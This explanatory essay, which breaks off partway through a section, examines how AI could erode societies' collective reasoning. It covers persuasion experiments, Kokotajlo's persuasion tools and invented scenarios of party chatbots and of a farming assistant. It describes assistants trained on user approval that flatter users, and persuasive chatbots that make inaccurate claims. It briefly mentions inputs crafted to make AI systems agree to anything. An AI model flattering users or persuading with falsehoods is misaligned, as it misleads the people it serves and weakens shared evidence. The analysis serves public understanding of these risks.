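# How AI could make humanity collectively irrational, and which steps could be stopped

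## What collective irrationality means and why it matters before superintelligence

Collective irrationality is a lasting loss of a society's ability to notice problems, agree on evidence, correct errors and act on what it knows. It can happen even while many individuals still reason well. It matters for advanced AI because a system that obeys perfectly will also carry out foolish orders. Much AI safety research tries to stop systems from pursuing goals that nobody gave them. If that research succeeds, the outcome will depend on what people ask for, and so on how well they reason together. By then, years of living with weaker AI could have damaged that ability, and an obedient system could make the damage permanent.

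### Language models, alignment and superintelligence

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers make one by training a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the internet. In *Will AI make us crazy?*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Stover (2023) points out that developers chose this writing more for quantity than quality, and that a chatbot can write text that sounds accurate but isn't.

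Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant. People, or other models in their place, rate its answers, and the developer adjusts it to make highly rated answers more likely. Developers also train newer models on tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing programs that run. Raters often prefer true answers, but they also prefer pleasant ones, and one of the stories below starts with that preference for pleasant answers.

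Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, which concerns the goals of whoever operates the system, from social alignment, which concerns the effects on everyone else. A political campaign's chatbot that wins votes by frightening people is directly aligned with the campaign but badly aligned with the country. In most routes to collective irrationality, each system similarly does roughly what its operator wants, and the harm falls on something the operators share.

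A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists. A decisive command is an order to a superintelligence with results that people could not later undo. Parliaments repeal bad taxes and generals call off bad advances because they see the harm before the job is finished, but a superintelligence might finish the job before anyone sees the harm.

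### Four functions and how each one fails

Societies need more than roads and power lines to act together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could bring about civilisational failure, adds institutions and practices for establishing facts, communicating decisions, resolving disagreements and coordinating responses. The definition of collective irrationality rests on a similar set of four functions, and each has a failure that an outsider could observe:

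- Noticing problems: someone sees that the bridge is cracking and gets word to people who can close it. When this function fails, the gap between the first evidence of a hazard and the first official response grows from one incident to the next.
- Sharing evidence: people who disagree still accept some of the same records, measurements and witnesses. When they no longer do, neither side of a factual dispute can name a finding that both would treat as settling it.
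- Correcting errors: a person or institution that turns out to be wrong changes course. The sign of failure is an agency that goes on basing decisions on a figure it has already withdrawn.
- Acting jointly: people who know what to do manage to do it. Failure here looks like a large majority that wants the same remedy and expects it to work, year after year, while nobody begins.

Error correction may matter most, since it can repair lapses in the other three. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that the most consequential AI safety failure may be the erosion of the mechanisms people use to detect, contest and correct errors, more than any single catastrophic output. If AI weakens those mechanisms, even a modest rate of mistakes can leave institutions fragile, because the mistakes persist. The paper recommends that safety reviews directly assess whether a system improves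 or degrades an institution's ability to correct itself.

That question is harder to answer than how much fake content exists, but it is more relevant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against treating the quantity of synthetic content as a sufficient measure of harm and looks instead at the effect on coordination and response. A country with a great deal of fabricated video could still recall a dangerous drug within a week, while a country with very little could take three years. Because the definition includes the word "lasting", a bad election season followed by recovery does not count.

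### How sensible people fail together

In this invented example, a town's water company investigates whenever more than 100 households complain in a week. One week the supply becomes contaminated and 2,000 households notice an odd taste. In the past, 40 percent of them would have phoned, and those 800 calls would have led to a prompt investigation. Now most people ask an AI assistant first. The assistant tells each household that an odd taste in one kitchen usually comes from old pipes, and suggests running the tap for a minute. In almost any other week, this advice would have been right for nearly everyone who asked. Only 4 percent go on to phone, so the company receives 80 calls and doesn't investigate.

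Nobody in the town was stupid or lying. The complaints had also served as an alarm, and each household's reasonable decision weakened it slightly. The town would have been safe if someone had counted the questions.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, describes the general pattern. One person whom a chatbot persuades to spend a lunch break in Central Park has a pleasant walk, but the park becomes unbearable if a million copies persuade a million people. Critch and Russell conclude that the right behaviour for a system depends on how many copies are running, so each copy needs at least a rough idea of how many others there are. Their fictional "Indulging Advice Bot" shows how social influence can make the problem worse. The bot does well in a six-month trial, and over half of people aged 20 to 30 come to use it. It often advises them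 to get some distance from their sources of stress. A person who hears this alone may briefly consider quitting a job and then drop the idea, but when friends all hear it, they find that they are thinking the same thing, and whole groups quit together. The trial had not recruited groups of friends, so it could not have revealed the problem.

Standards of evidence can spread in the same way. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that once enough people accept claims on weaker grounds, the whole body of shared knowledge becomes less justified. The lower common standard also affects individuals, because it makes careful checking look eccentric. The two effects could reinforce each other, though the argument is philosophical and includes no estimate of how many people would be enough.

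### Where the worry came from

In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how AI might go wrong without a sudden robot uprising. Part of his argument is that machine learning is good at reaching goals that are easy to measure, so those goals may crowd out the ones people really care about. One of his examples, which he credits Wei Dai with sharpening, is "Persuading me, vs. helping me figure out what's true".

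Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, replied in the comments with a list of scenarios that he thought the post had omitted or underplayed. The first was "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane." (A meme here is an idea that spreads by getting people to repeat it.) Christiano classed this as a different problem from intent alignment, his term for getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants, though he thought that aligned AI might help with it. Wei Dai was not sure the two problems were separate. To him the scenario looked like an extreme case of Christiano's own point about measurement, since it is easy to measure whether somebody has changed their mind. Either way, success at intent alignment would not by itself remove the danger, because even an aligned system will run a persuasion campaign for an operator who wants one.

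Wei Dai's one-liner was part of a broader argument about what he called human safety problems. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, and on inputs designed to fool them. He saw no reason to expect human judgement to be different. He thought people probably judge sensibly only within a small range of possible situations, and that even a well-meaning AI could push them out of it. It could give them power faster than their moral habits adjust, or offer pleasures they cannot resist. If someone sincerely asked it for help with a moral question, it could produce an argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

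Other researchers thought the analogy was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly, and explicit reasoning has worked in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Wei Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, but replied that both can be biased in the same direction when someone badly wants to reach a conclusion. The disagreement is mainly about how much more persuasive an AI can be than human propagandists and salesmen, and neither side had data on this in that exchange.

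In October 2020, Wei Dai's list *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* gained an entry for a slower version, in which persuasion tools or some other narrow AI badly damage collective reasoning and humanity stumbles into one disaster or another. Daniel Kokotajlo has explored persuasion tools in more detail.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, described a similar fear to the *Guardian* in March 2023. He said the danger was that people would use technology to become "mutually unintelligible", until they no longer acted with enough understanding and self-interest to survive. "We die through insanity, essentially," he said. Landymore reports in *VR Pioneer Warns That AI Could Drive Us All Insane* that Lanier thinks talk of AI taking over the world is "ridiculous", so his worry does not depend on superintelligence. He thought chatbots might give users back some of the choice that recommendation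 feeds had taken away, but he also feared that they would make fake news faster and cheaper to produce. Stover connects his warning to dependence on AI, arguing that people who no longer need to acquire knowledge or put thoughts into words might eventually find it impossible to understand one another.

These are warnings by thoughtful people, and nothing in them shows that the process has begun.

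### Where the stories end

Writers differ on when the damage becomes final. In the "Production Web" story in *TASRA*, companies automate their management under competitive pressure, then trade more and more with other automated companies. People lose control gradually, without anyone giving a fatal order, and cannot agree when to slow down or stop. Christiano, answering a critic who wanted more emphasis on robot armies, blamed the earlier point at which everything slips out of control, because he thought nothing could be done by the time armies appear. He also defended an ending in which military leaders issue an order and find it ignored.

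Each story below ends with the system obeying a human order. This separates human misjudgement from machine disobedience, which are otherwise easy to confuse, and gives each story a definite event to prevent. It also makes the stories less realistic, since humans could lose control gradually, without any single command. What such a command might contain needs separate treatment. Much of the analysis would still apply to a different ending, because a society that cannot agree on evidence is badly placed both to choose good orders and to halt a gradual handover.

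### Haven't people always been irrational?

The claim is that AI could make societies lastingly worse at the four functions than they are now. Sceptics can rightly point out that crowds have always believed absurd things and that every new medium has frightened some people, but the claim doesn't assume that societies were ever highly rational.

AI is usually compared to printing. Presses in fifteenth-century Europe soon produced a handbook for witch-hunters, and in the next century they printed the pamphlets of the Reformation, so printing is often partly blamed for the religious wars that followed. It also let scholars in different cities consult identical texts and correct one another's mistakes. The comparison shows that early alarm is a poor guide to how a medium turns out, and that societies can build institutions to limit the harm it does. But roughly two hundred years passed between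 Gutenberg's press and the first scientific journals, and a society that faces a decisive command within decades may not have that long.

Radio did its damage faster, and its effects depended heavily on who controlled it. The Nazi government took control of German broadcasting in 1933 and promoted cheap receivers. In Rwanda in 1994, the station RTLM urged its listeners to kill their Tutsi neighbours. Elsewhere, radio carried storm warnings and let people under occupation hear news their rulers wanted to hide. Nothing about AI chatbots makes decline inevitable either, but they differ from radio in one important way. Everyone listening to a broadcast hears the same words, and an opponent can listen and reply. A chatbot can tell each person something different in private, which leaves critics with no common text to answer. We would need evidence from chatbots themselves to know how much this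 difference matters.

Humanity's survival of past destructive beliefs also doesn't show that it would survive future ones. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* compares such beliefs to pathogens, because one that kills its hosts too quickly stops spreading. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa slaughtered their cattle in response to a prophecy, and famine followed. The essay overstates the case by treating the belief as having died with the community it destroyed, since the Xhosa remain one of South Africa's largest peoples. The mechanism is more convincing than the example. The ideologies that lasted were ones their holders could survive, and people elsewhere were left to learn from the rest. If a decisive command affected all of humanity, there would be nobody elsewhere to learn from it.

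Some of the recent alarm also deserves scepticism. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a widely shared economic model in which AI erodes the common stock of general knowledge. In the model, that stock collapses only if people's effort responds very strongly to incentives and the AI's precision passes a threshold. With other values, capable AI and a thriving stock of knowledge coexist. Popular summaries nevertheless presented the collapse as mathematically guaranteed. History and theory leave serious decline possible but unproven, so the case for it has to rest on the individual steps that would lead there.

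### Six ways it could happen

Each story is a chain of steps in which every step depends on the one before it, so preventing one step can stop the rest. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) identifies some of the same dangers, including AI systems that take in one another's distorted reports, people whose thinking weakens from disuse, and a public that frames every question the same way because its AI assistants all do.

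1. Rival groups use AI persuasion on their opponents and on their own members, until neither side can hear the other's evidence.
2. Assistants that learned to please their users agree with them too readily, and millions of people drift away from reality with a machine's encouragement.
3. Fake evidence and fake people become so cheap, and checking so expensive, that the public gives up on telling true from false.
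4. People hand more and more of their thinking to AI and lose the skill they would need to catch its mistakes.
5. Leaders come to depend on AI advice with a hidden slant, and the advisers who might have objected lose their influence or their jobs.
6. Discoveries and upheavals arrive faster than courts, schools, scientists and voters can absorb them, and a confused society has to make its largest decisions in a hurry.

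## Rival groups use AI persuasion on opponents and on their own members

In the first story, which is entirely invented, two rival parties use AI systems that argue better than people do, and each party is only trying to win. Their country has to decide whether to build a sea barrier around its largest port, as one party wants, or move the residents inland, as the other wants.

1. AI out-persuades people. A chatbot that talks with voters about the barrier changes more minds than either party's best volunteers.
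2. Both parties deploy it cheaply. Each runs its own version and feeds it whatever the party knows about a voter, including her age, her past donations and whether her cellar has flooded.
3. Each party also uses it on its own members. The builders' app answers any doubt a member has about the barrier and explains what is wrong with the movers' latest argument. After two years, few members on either side could state the other side's case in words that its supporters would accept.
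4. People learn to treat any good argument as an attack. An engineer publishes measurements showing that the seabed under the planned barrier is sinking, and half the country wants to know whose software wrote her report.
5. Joint decisions go to whoever has the most persuasive machinery. The builders have more money and a better chatbot, so they win the vote, and the barrier goes up on sinking ground.

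People in the country can no longer share evidence, so they can't correct the country's mistake. A vote on what to tell a superintelligence would have the same problem.

### Kokotajlo's persuasion tools

The argument behind this story dates from November 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, described six kinds of technology that could change people's minds:

- Analysers study an audience and test messages on it. Campaigns already do this with focus groups and by showing different versions of an advert to different people.
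- Feeders are the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see. Kokotajlo thought biased selection was a much bigger problem than fake news.
- Chatbots talk to millions of people. A company could build one to keep users engaged and later retrain it to persuade them.
- Coaches stay in the background, read the conversation and tell a human persuader what to say next.
- Drugs might make people more suggestible. He had only rumours to go on here, and imagined a mild drug working together with a coach or chatbot.
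- "Imperius curses", which take their name from a mind-control spell in the Harry Potter books, are inputs that make the target agree to almost anything. He presumed they wouldn't work on humans. They might work on AI systems, because an attacker can steal a copy of an AI and experiment on it until something succeeds.

Most of these persuasion tools existed in weak form in 2020, and Kokotajlo gave several reasons to expect them to improve before AI matched humans in general ability. Software can learn from millions of conversations at once, whereas earlier propagandists learned slowly from noisy signals. Small gains would also matter, because a coach that makes a request 30 percent more likely to succeed is valuable to anyone who makes many requests.

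Kokotajlo predicted that ideologies would use AI persuasion tools to win over outsiders and to strengthen the beliefs of their own followers. The larger ideologies would have more money and data, so their tools would be better. He expected this to leave fewer and stronger ideologies, each with fewer splinter groups. One reader replied that the number might stay the same while each ideology became "stickier", which would still make honest debate harder and leave fewer sources that all sides trust. Kokotajlo answered that perhaps he had been wrong to emphasise the number. The invented country follows the reader's version, since it has two parties at both the start and the end.

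Another commenter doubted that the problem was about AI. The commenter argued that some values have always spread more easily than others, and that those that spread in the future will probably be close to the ones people already hold, so better persuasion shouldn't convert anyone to something bizarre. Kokotajlo mostly agreed, but he wasn't sure this would hold if technology changed faster than ideas could adapt.

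He labelled the whole post as speculation. He did not think Wei Dai's scenario of mass insanity was likely, and expected gradual progress, better defences and a moderate decline in collective reasoning. He put the chance that this problem was more important than AI alignment at 5 percent. Even a moderate decline worried him, because a society that gets worse at noticing problems will also get worse at noticing problems with AI.

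### How persuasive AI has become

Kokotajlo had no large experiments on AI conversation to draw on. Researchers have since run several, and the results support the first step of the story more strongly than he might have expected.

In the largest of these experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked adults in the UK to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Each person then chatted with one of 19 language models, instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. The preprint reports 76,977 participants, while a summary of the version in *Science* gives 42,357. The larger number is the sum of three studies, so anyone who joined more than one would be counted more than once, which may explain the gap.

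The average conversation lasted nine minutes. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

Opinions about candidates moved less. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election, and for the leading candidates in Canada and Poland in 2025. About 2,300 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point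 scale, roughly four times the average effect of adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that moving people by a couple of points was "not a huge effect", though he thought it was substantially more than an advert would achieve. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports double-digit shifts in a smaller test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, perhaps because few voters already had firm views on psychedelics.

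*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion, which neither set of experiments above did. To give the humans a fair chance, the researchers ran a tournament with 1,154 online workers to find the most persuasive, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and later hired professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. They offered the best performers up to £1,000 and let the debaters choose the policy issues. Every persuader then held text conversations with strangers, who did not know whether a human or an AI was typing.

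| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Tournament winners | 4 days' notice and about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 7 days' notice, after a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 21 days' notice and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
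| AI | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 |

The coaching tool showed debaters which of their earlier conversations had worked and what the AI would have said in their place. It narrowed the gap in persuasiveness between the debaters and the AI but didn't close it. Of people who began by opposing the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with humans, depending on the group.

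In the last experiment, canvassers and an AI asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers usually speak to people but here had to type, and little money was at stake. The result therefore shows only that the AI was more persuasive in typed conversations about small sums, but a growing share of political argument now happens in typed conversations with strangers.

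### Why it works

The AI's advantage comes mostly from writing faster and at greater length. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Among both humans and AI, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds.

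In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible with several strategies from political psychology, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to offer facts and evidence worked best, and was 27 percent more effective than the plain instruction. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion.

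Nobody knows why the number of claims matters so much. Each claim may persuade people a little more, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular person. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The last would be the most worrying for collective reasoning, because an AI can produce a long list of arguments for any position.

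More persuasion often came with less accuracy. The researchers in the 2025 study checked over 466,000 claims and rated 81 percent of them accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, which the researchers estimated would move opinions by 16 points, nearly 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate. Lin and colleagues found that their chatbots made more false claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates, despite instructions to stay truthful. Rand warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission", which counting false statements would not detect.

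The persuasion doesn't seem to come from the false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. But in the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how often the partner said false things (a correlation of 0.05). A campaign with a weak case can therefore add false claims to its argument, and its audience probably won't notice.

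Studies of conspiracy beliefs show the same symmetry. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that dialogues with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect persisted two months later. In 2026 Costello and other colleagues reported that language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracies. The first result is encouraging because it suggests that many people with strange beliefs will respond to evidence if somebody patiently supplies it. But together the two studies suggest that whether an AI weakens or strengthens such beliefs depends on who gives it instructions.

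### Cheap chatbots and personal data

In the story both parties can afford a persuasive chatbot, which is plausible because persuasiveness doesn't depend mainly on having the largest model. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training with ten times more computing power would make a model about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o with different post-training were 3.5 points apart, though they probably used similar computing power.

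The researchers also built a cheap way to make a chatbot more persuasive. They trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the second model picked one. This raised a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points of persuasion to about 9, which matched the older version of GPT-4o. Someone has to gather the conversations first, but a national campaign could collect 56,000 during its normal work. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public.

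The evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive is weaker. Many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring each message to the listener, and McKenna's *Sophistry on Steroids?* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 became significantly more persuasive than humans once it knew details such as its opponent's age, gender and politics. Later studies found smaller effects. The 2025 study tried three methods of personalisation, including training on people's demographic details and stated reasons, and they added 0.43 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Personal data doesn't seem to matter much once a conversation has started, though it could still help a campaign decide whom to contact, which these experiments didn't test.

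### Groups that persuade themselves

Kokotajlo expected some people to use persuasion tools on themselves to strengthen beliefs they already held. He also expected communities to hoard their own chat logs and emails, because the data would help them keep members loyal. Persuasion within a group would do more lasting damage than the contest between groups, because a member who talks only to her own party's chatbot doesn't hear the other side, while the contest at least exposes voters to both.

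Evidence on this is thin, and the closest comes from Lin and colleagues. In the US, Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.2 points more likely to say they would vote than those who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot. The matching difference among Harris supporters was 2.1 points. The chatbots raised enthusiasm on their own side and had no significant effect on the other side's willingness to vote. Results in Poland were mixed, and in Canada there was no significant overall effect. Canadian supporters who had started out less than certain to vote became more certain, by over 5 points, while Carney supporters who had started at 100 percent became slightly less certain. Part of that pattern would be expected anyway, because extreme answers tend to move towards the middle when people answer the same question twice.

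All of this evidence concerns a single short conversation, and people can become keener to vote and still understand the other side. An experiment to test the third step could give party members an AI that defended the party line for a year, then ask them to explain the opposing case and check whether the other side's supporters recognised it as their own. Without such an experiment, this step rests on analogy with what partisan newspapers and closed communities have done to people. An assistant that just tells users what pleases them may have a milder form of the same effect, even if nobody is using it to persuade them.

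### Reach

The experimenters had a large advantage over a real campaign because they paid people to take part. Participants in the 2026 study typically spent 14 minutes discussing policy. Most people would not spend that long talking to a party's chatbot, and the people willing to do so have often already made up their minds.

Suppose a country has 50 million voters, and a campaign's chatbot has real conversations with 4 percent of them, or 2 million people. If 4 percent of those people switch their vote to the campaign, it gains 80,000 votes, or 0.16 percent of the electorate. If all of these votes come from one rival, the gap between the two changes by twice as much, 0.32 percentage points. This could decide a close election, but it would hardly change what the country believes.

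The assumption that 4 percent switch is reasonable. Lin and colleagues found that the share of Americans who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after they talked to a pro-Harris chatbot, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after they talked to a pro-Trump one. In Canada the equivalent figures were about 5 and 7 points. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* quotes a press report that counts only people who had not planned to vote for the chatbot's candidate. According to that report, one in 21 switched to Harris and one in 35 to Trump.

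But people gave these answers right after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants in September 2026, between 5 and 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor humans had a detectable effect on donations. If the effect on votes faded at the same rate, a campaign that finished its conversations many months before the election would keep around 11,000 of its 80,000 votes. To keep more, it would have to talk to people shortly before they voted, or talk to them repeatedly. It is unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

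The other 4 percent, the share of voters who agree to talk, is a guess, and it matters far more because audience size can vary much more than persuasiveness. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would win another 80,000 votes, while reaching 40 percent of voters would win another 720,000. Platforms could keep the audience small by requiring users to prove who they are, and a rival campaign with a similar chatbot would cancel much of the remaining effect.

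A group can get around the problem of reach in two ways. It can own an assistant that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a company that gave such an assistant a slight political lean would not need to persuade anyone to start talking. A group can also persuade its own side. A party's members already open its app and read its messages, so the third step of the story has plenty of listeners. The small number of votes in the calculation is therefore reassuring about elections but much less so about collective reasoning, because two equally matched campaigns could leave the vote count unchanged while each hardened its own supporters' views.

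### Are people hard to fool?

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that people are much less gullible than those who worry about propaganda assume. As McKenna summarises the argument, anyone who believed whatever others told them would have been easy to exploit, so humans evolved to look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart. As a result, mass persuasion usually has small effects. Political advertising, for example, shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point on a realistic estimate. If listeners' wariness is what limits persuasion, better technology won't make it much more effective.

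The experiments only partly fit this view. The 13-point shift shrank to 2, as if people had returned to their old opinions once the persuader had gone. But vigilance should also help people notice falsehoods, and the participants were almost completely unable to do that. This may be because people judge the speaker more than the claims. Liars often have a shifty manner or an obvious motive, but a polite stranger in a text chat shows neither.

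McKenna accepts much of Mercier's case but still thinks we should worry. When he wrote, the evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as a human. The 2026 experiments have superseded that evidence, but his main argument doesn't require AI to be more persuasive than people. Anyone with the resources to build a system that produces good arguments can easily use it on a huge scale. A few powerful actors could then dominate what he calls the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people draw on when they discuss public questions. Even if every argument in it were sound and people judged each one carefully, it would still contain mostly what those actors wanted there.

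This is also the best support for the last step of the story. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways influence could concentrate. It could go to the governments, companies and campaigns that can afford the best systems or, if everyone can afford them, to the companies that make them, since those companies decide which positions their models will argue for. They also consider the opposite possibility, that cheap persuasion helps small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. Kokotajlo thought the truth might prevail if every side had equally good argument-making software, but he considered this unlikely because it hadn't happened in two decades of the internet. He was more hopeful about particular subjects where people could set rules for the debate.

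### When every good argument looks like an attack

Vigilance also has a downside. Wei Dai once imagined a system that would take any conclusion and any audience and return the most convincing arguments available. Anyone who joined a discussion would then risk having their values hijacked. Kokotajlo's post also cites another writer, Benquo, who asked whether most people already live in a world where taking arguments at face value is "a security vulnerability". In such a world, a sensible person ignores clever arguments and looks at whether the speaker seems to be on their side.

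If Mercier is right that people are good at resisting persuasion, the first step of the story is less likely, but the fourth is more likely. The better people are at defending themselves, the sooner they will stop listening when persuasion becomes easy to produce. Each person's decision to stop listening is reasonable, but it means that the engineer can't get people to listen about the sinking seabed.

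So far there is little sign of this happening. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and they changed their minds anyway. In other research, labelling messages as AI-written hasn't reduced their effect. People who had begun to treat every machine-made argument as an attack would have behaved differently. But the participants were paid to talk and had little previous experience of skilled AI persuasion. The experiments measured whether their opinions changed, which is little evidence of how they would respond to a human expert after years of hearing from such chatbots. Asking the same people every year whether they would believe an inconvenient finding from an unfamiliar scientist would give earlier warning than another test of the newest model's persuasiveness.

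### Measures against each step

Developers could decide not to train models to change people's minds, which would matter because post-training can increase persuasiveness by as much as half. Vargiu and Nai want companies to disclose what they train their models to do, so that outsiders can check. But a model may become more persuasive unintentionally. The newer version of GPT-4o was far more persuasive than the older one before any researcher had trained it to persuade. A ban on such training would also be hard to enforce on someone with a small open model and a laptop. The data may be easier to guard than the models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does not share most transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because conversations labelled with how much they changed someone's mind would be good training data. Withholding them slows down anyone who can't gather such conversations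 themselves.

Some developers also set thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, listed persuasion among a handful of risks to track, but the company removed persuasion from the list in April 2025 and said it would deal with it through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Such a threshold might cover a model that could talk an official into handing over a weapon. It probably wouldn't cover two parties that each shift their own supporters' views by a few points, legally and in public, because no single conversation does severe harm. Usage rules have a different limit, since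 they apply only to customers of the company that writes them.

The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. This may deter the worst products, such as a chatbot that pushes vulnerable people into ruinous purchases. It doesn't fit the persuasion that worked best in the experiments, in which a polite conversation partner offered many facts, most of them correct. A law that banned this would also ban good teaching. Regulators could perhaps act against a campaign whose chatbot made false claims a third of the time, but they would first have to see its conversations, which are private.

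Disclosure has the most support of any measure. The AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, and Vargiu and Nai expect similar rules to become part of campaign law. Disclosure looks weak as a defence against persuasion, because participants in the US election experiment already knew they were talking to an AI with an agenda. It is still worth having for other reasons, such as making it harder for one operator to pose as many people. But it could also contribute to the fourth step if people learned to dismiss anything with a label, including an accurate warning.

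The evidence points to slowing the chatbots down, a measure that has received much less attention. Based on the 2026 results, a rule limiting political chatbots to short messages at human typing speed would remove their advantage over a good debater in any one conversation. A campaign could still hold a million slow conversations at once, so outreach would need a limit too. The rule would also take away some of the information that helps people abandon conspiracy theories.

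Individuals could also use filters. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* describes a prototype that shows users how an AI infers their politics from their social media posts, and offers to blur the data by adding typos. People in Indonesia who discussed it liked seeing the inferences but disagreed about the typos. Hiding personal data protects privacy, but it won't do much to help people think independently, because tailoring adds less than a point of persuasion. A stronger filter would be an AI that reads incoming arguments and warns its user about the misleading ones. One of Kokotajlo's readers could think of only two defences that would work in the long run. Either AI learns to tell correct arguments from merely persuasive ones, which would require solving some very old problems in philosophy, or people retreat into a bubble of trusted AIs and friends and block everything else. The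 bubble would be much easier to build, but outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from a party app that hardens its own members' views.

Hardly anything on this list would interfere with that app, because its users chose it, they know it is an AI, and it might not tell them anything false. A law could at least require parties to publish the instructions they give their chatbots, as some platforms already publish political adverts. Opponents and journalists could then respond to those instructions, although the law would not make members read the responses.

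## Assistants that agree with their users weaken contact with reality

An assistant can distort what people believe even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In another invented story, a fungus is killing a country's wheat and will keep spreading unless nearly every farmer burns the infected fields. Most of the farmers use the same AI assistant.

1. The company that makes the assistant rewards approval. Users press a thumbs-up button when they like an answer, and post-training makes answers of that kind more common.
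2. The assistant learns to flatter. A farmer called Marta asks whether this year's new seed could be killing her wheat, and it tells her that she has spotted something the experts missed.
3. Marta takes the agreement as evidence. She asks again whenever she finds another dead patch, and after ten encouraging replies she is almost sure.
4. She talks less to people who might disagree. Her brother, who studied plant diseases, keeps saying that it's a fungus, so she stops bringing it up with him.
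5. Small groups settle into separate realities. Marta finds forty other farmers who blame the seed. Farmers in the next valley blame a fertiliser, and others blame phone masts. The assistant writes each group's newsletter and answers its members' doubts. When the government asks everyone to burn their infected fields, most of the groups refuse, for different reasons.

Every farmer noticed the problem and many worked hard on it, but they failed to act together because they no longer accepted the same evidence about its cause. Nobody intended this, not even the company, which only wanted people to like its product.

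### How approval becomes flattery

In post-training, developers often use a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will like. If people like agreement even slightly more than correction, training can make the assistant habitually agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Researchers call this habit sycophancy.

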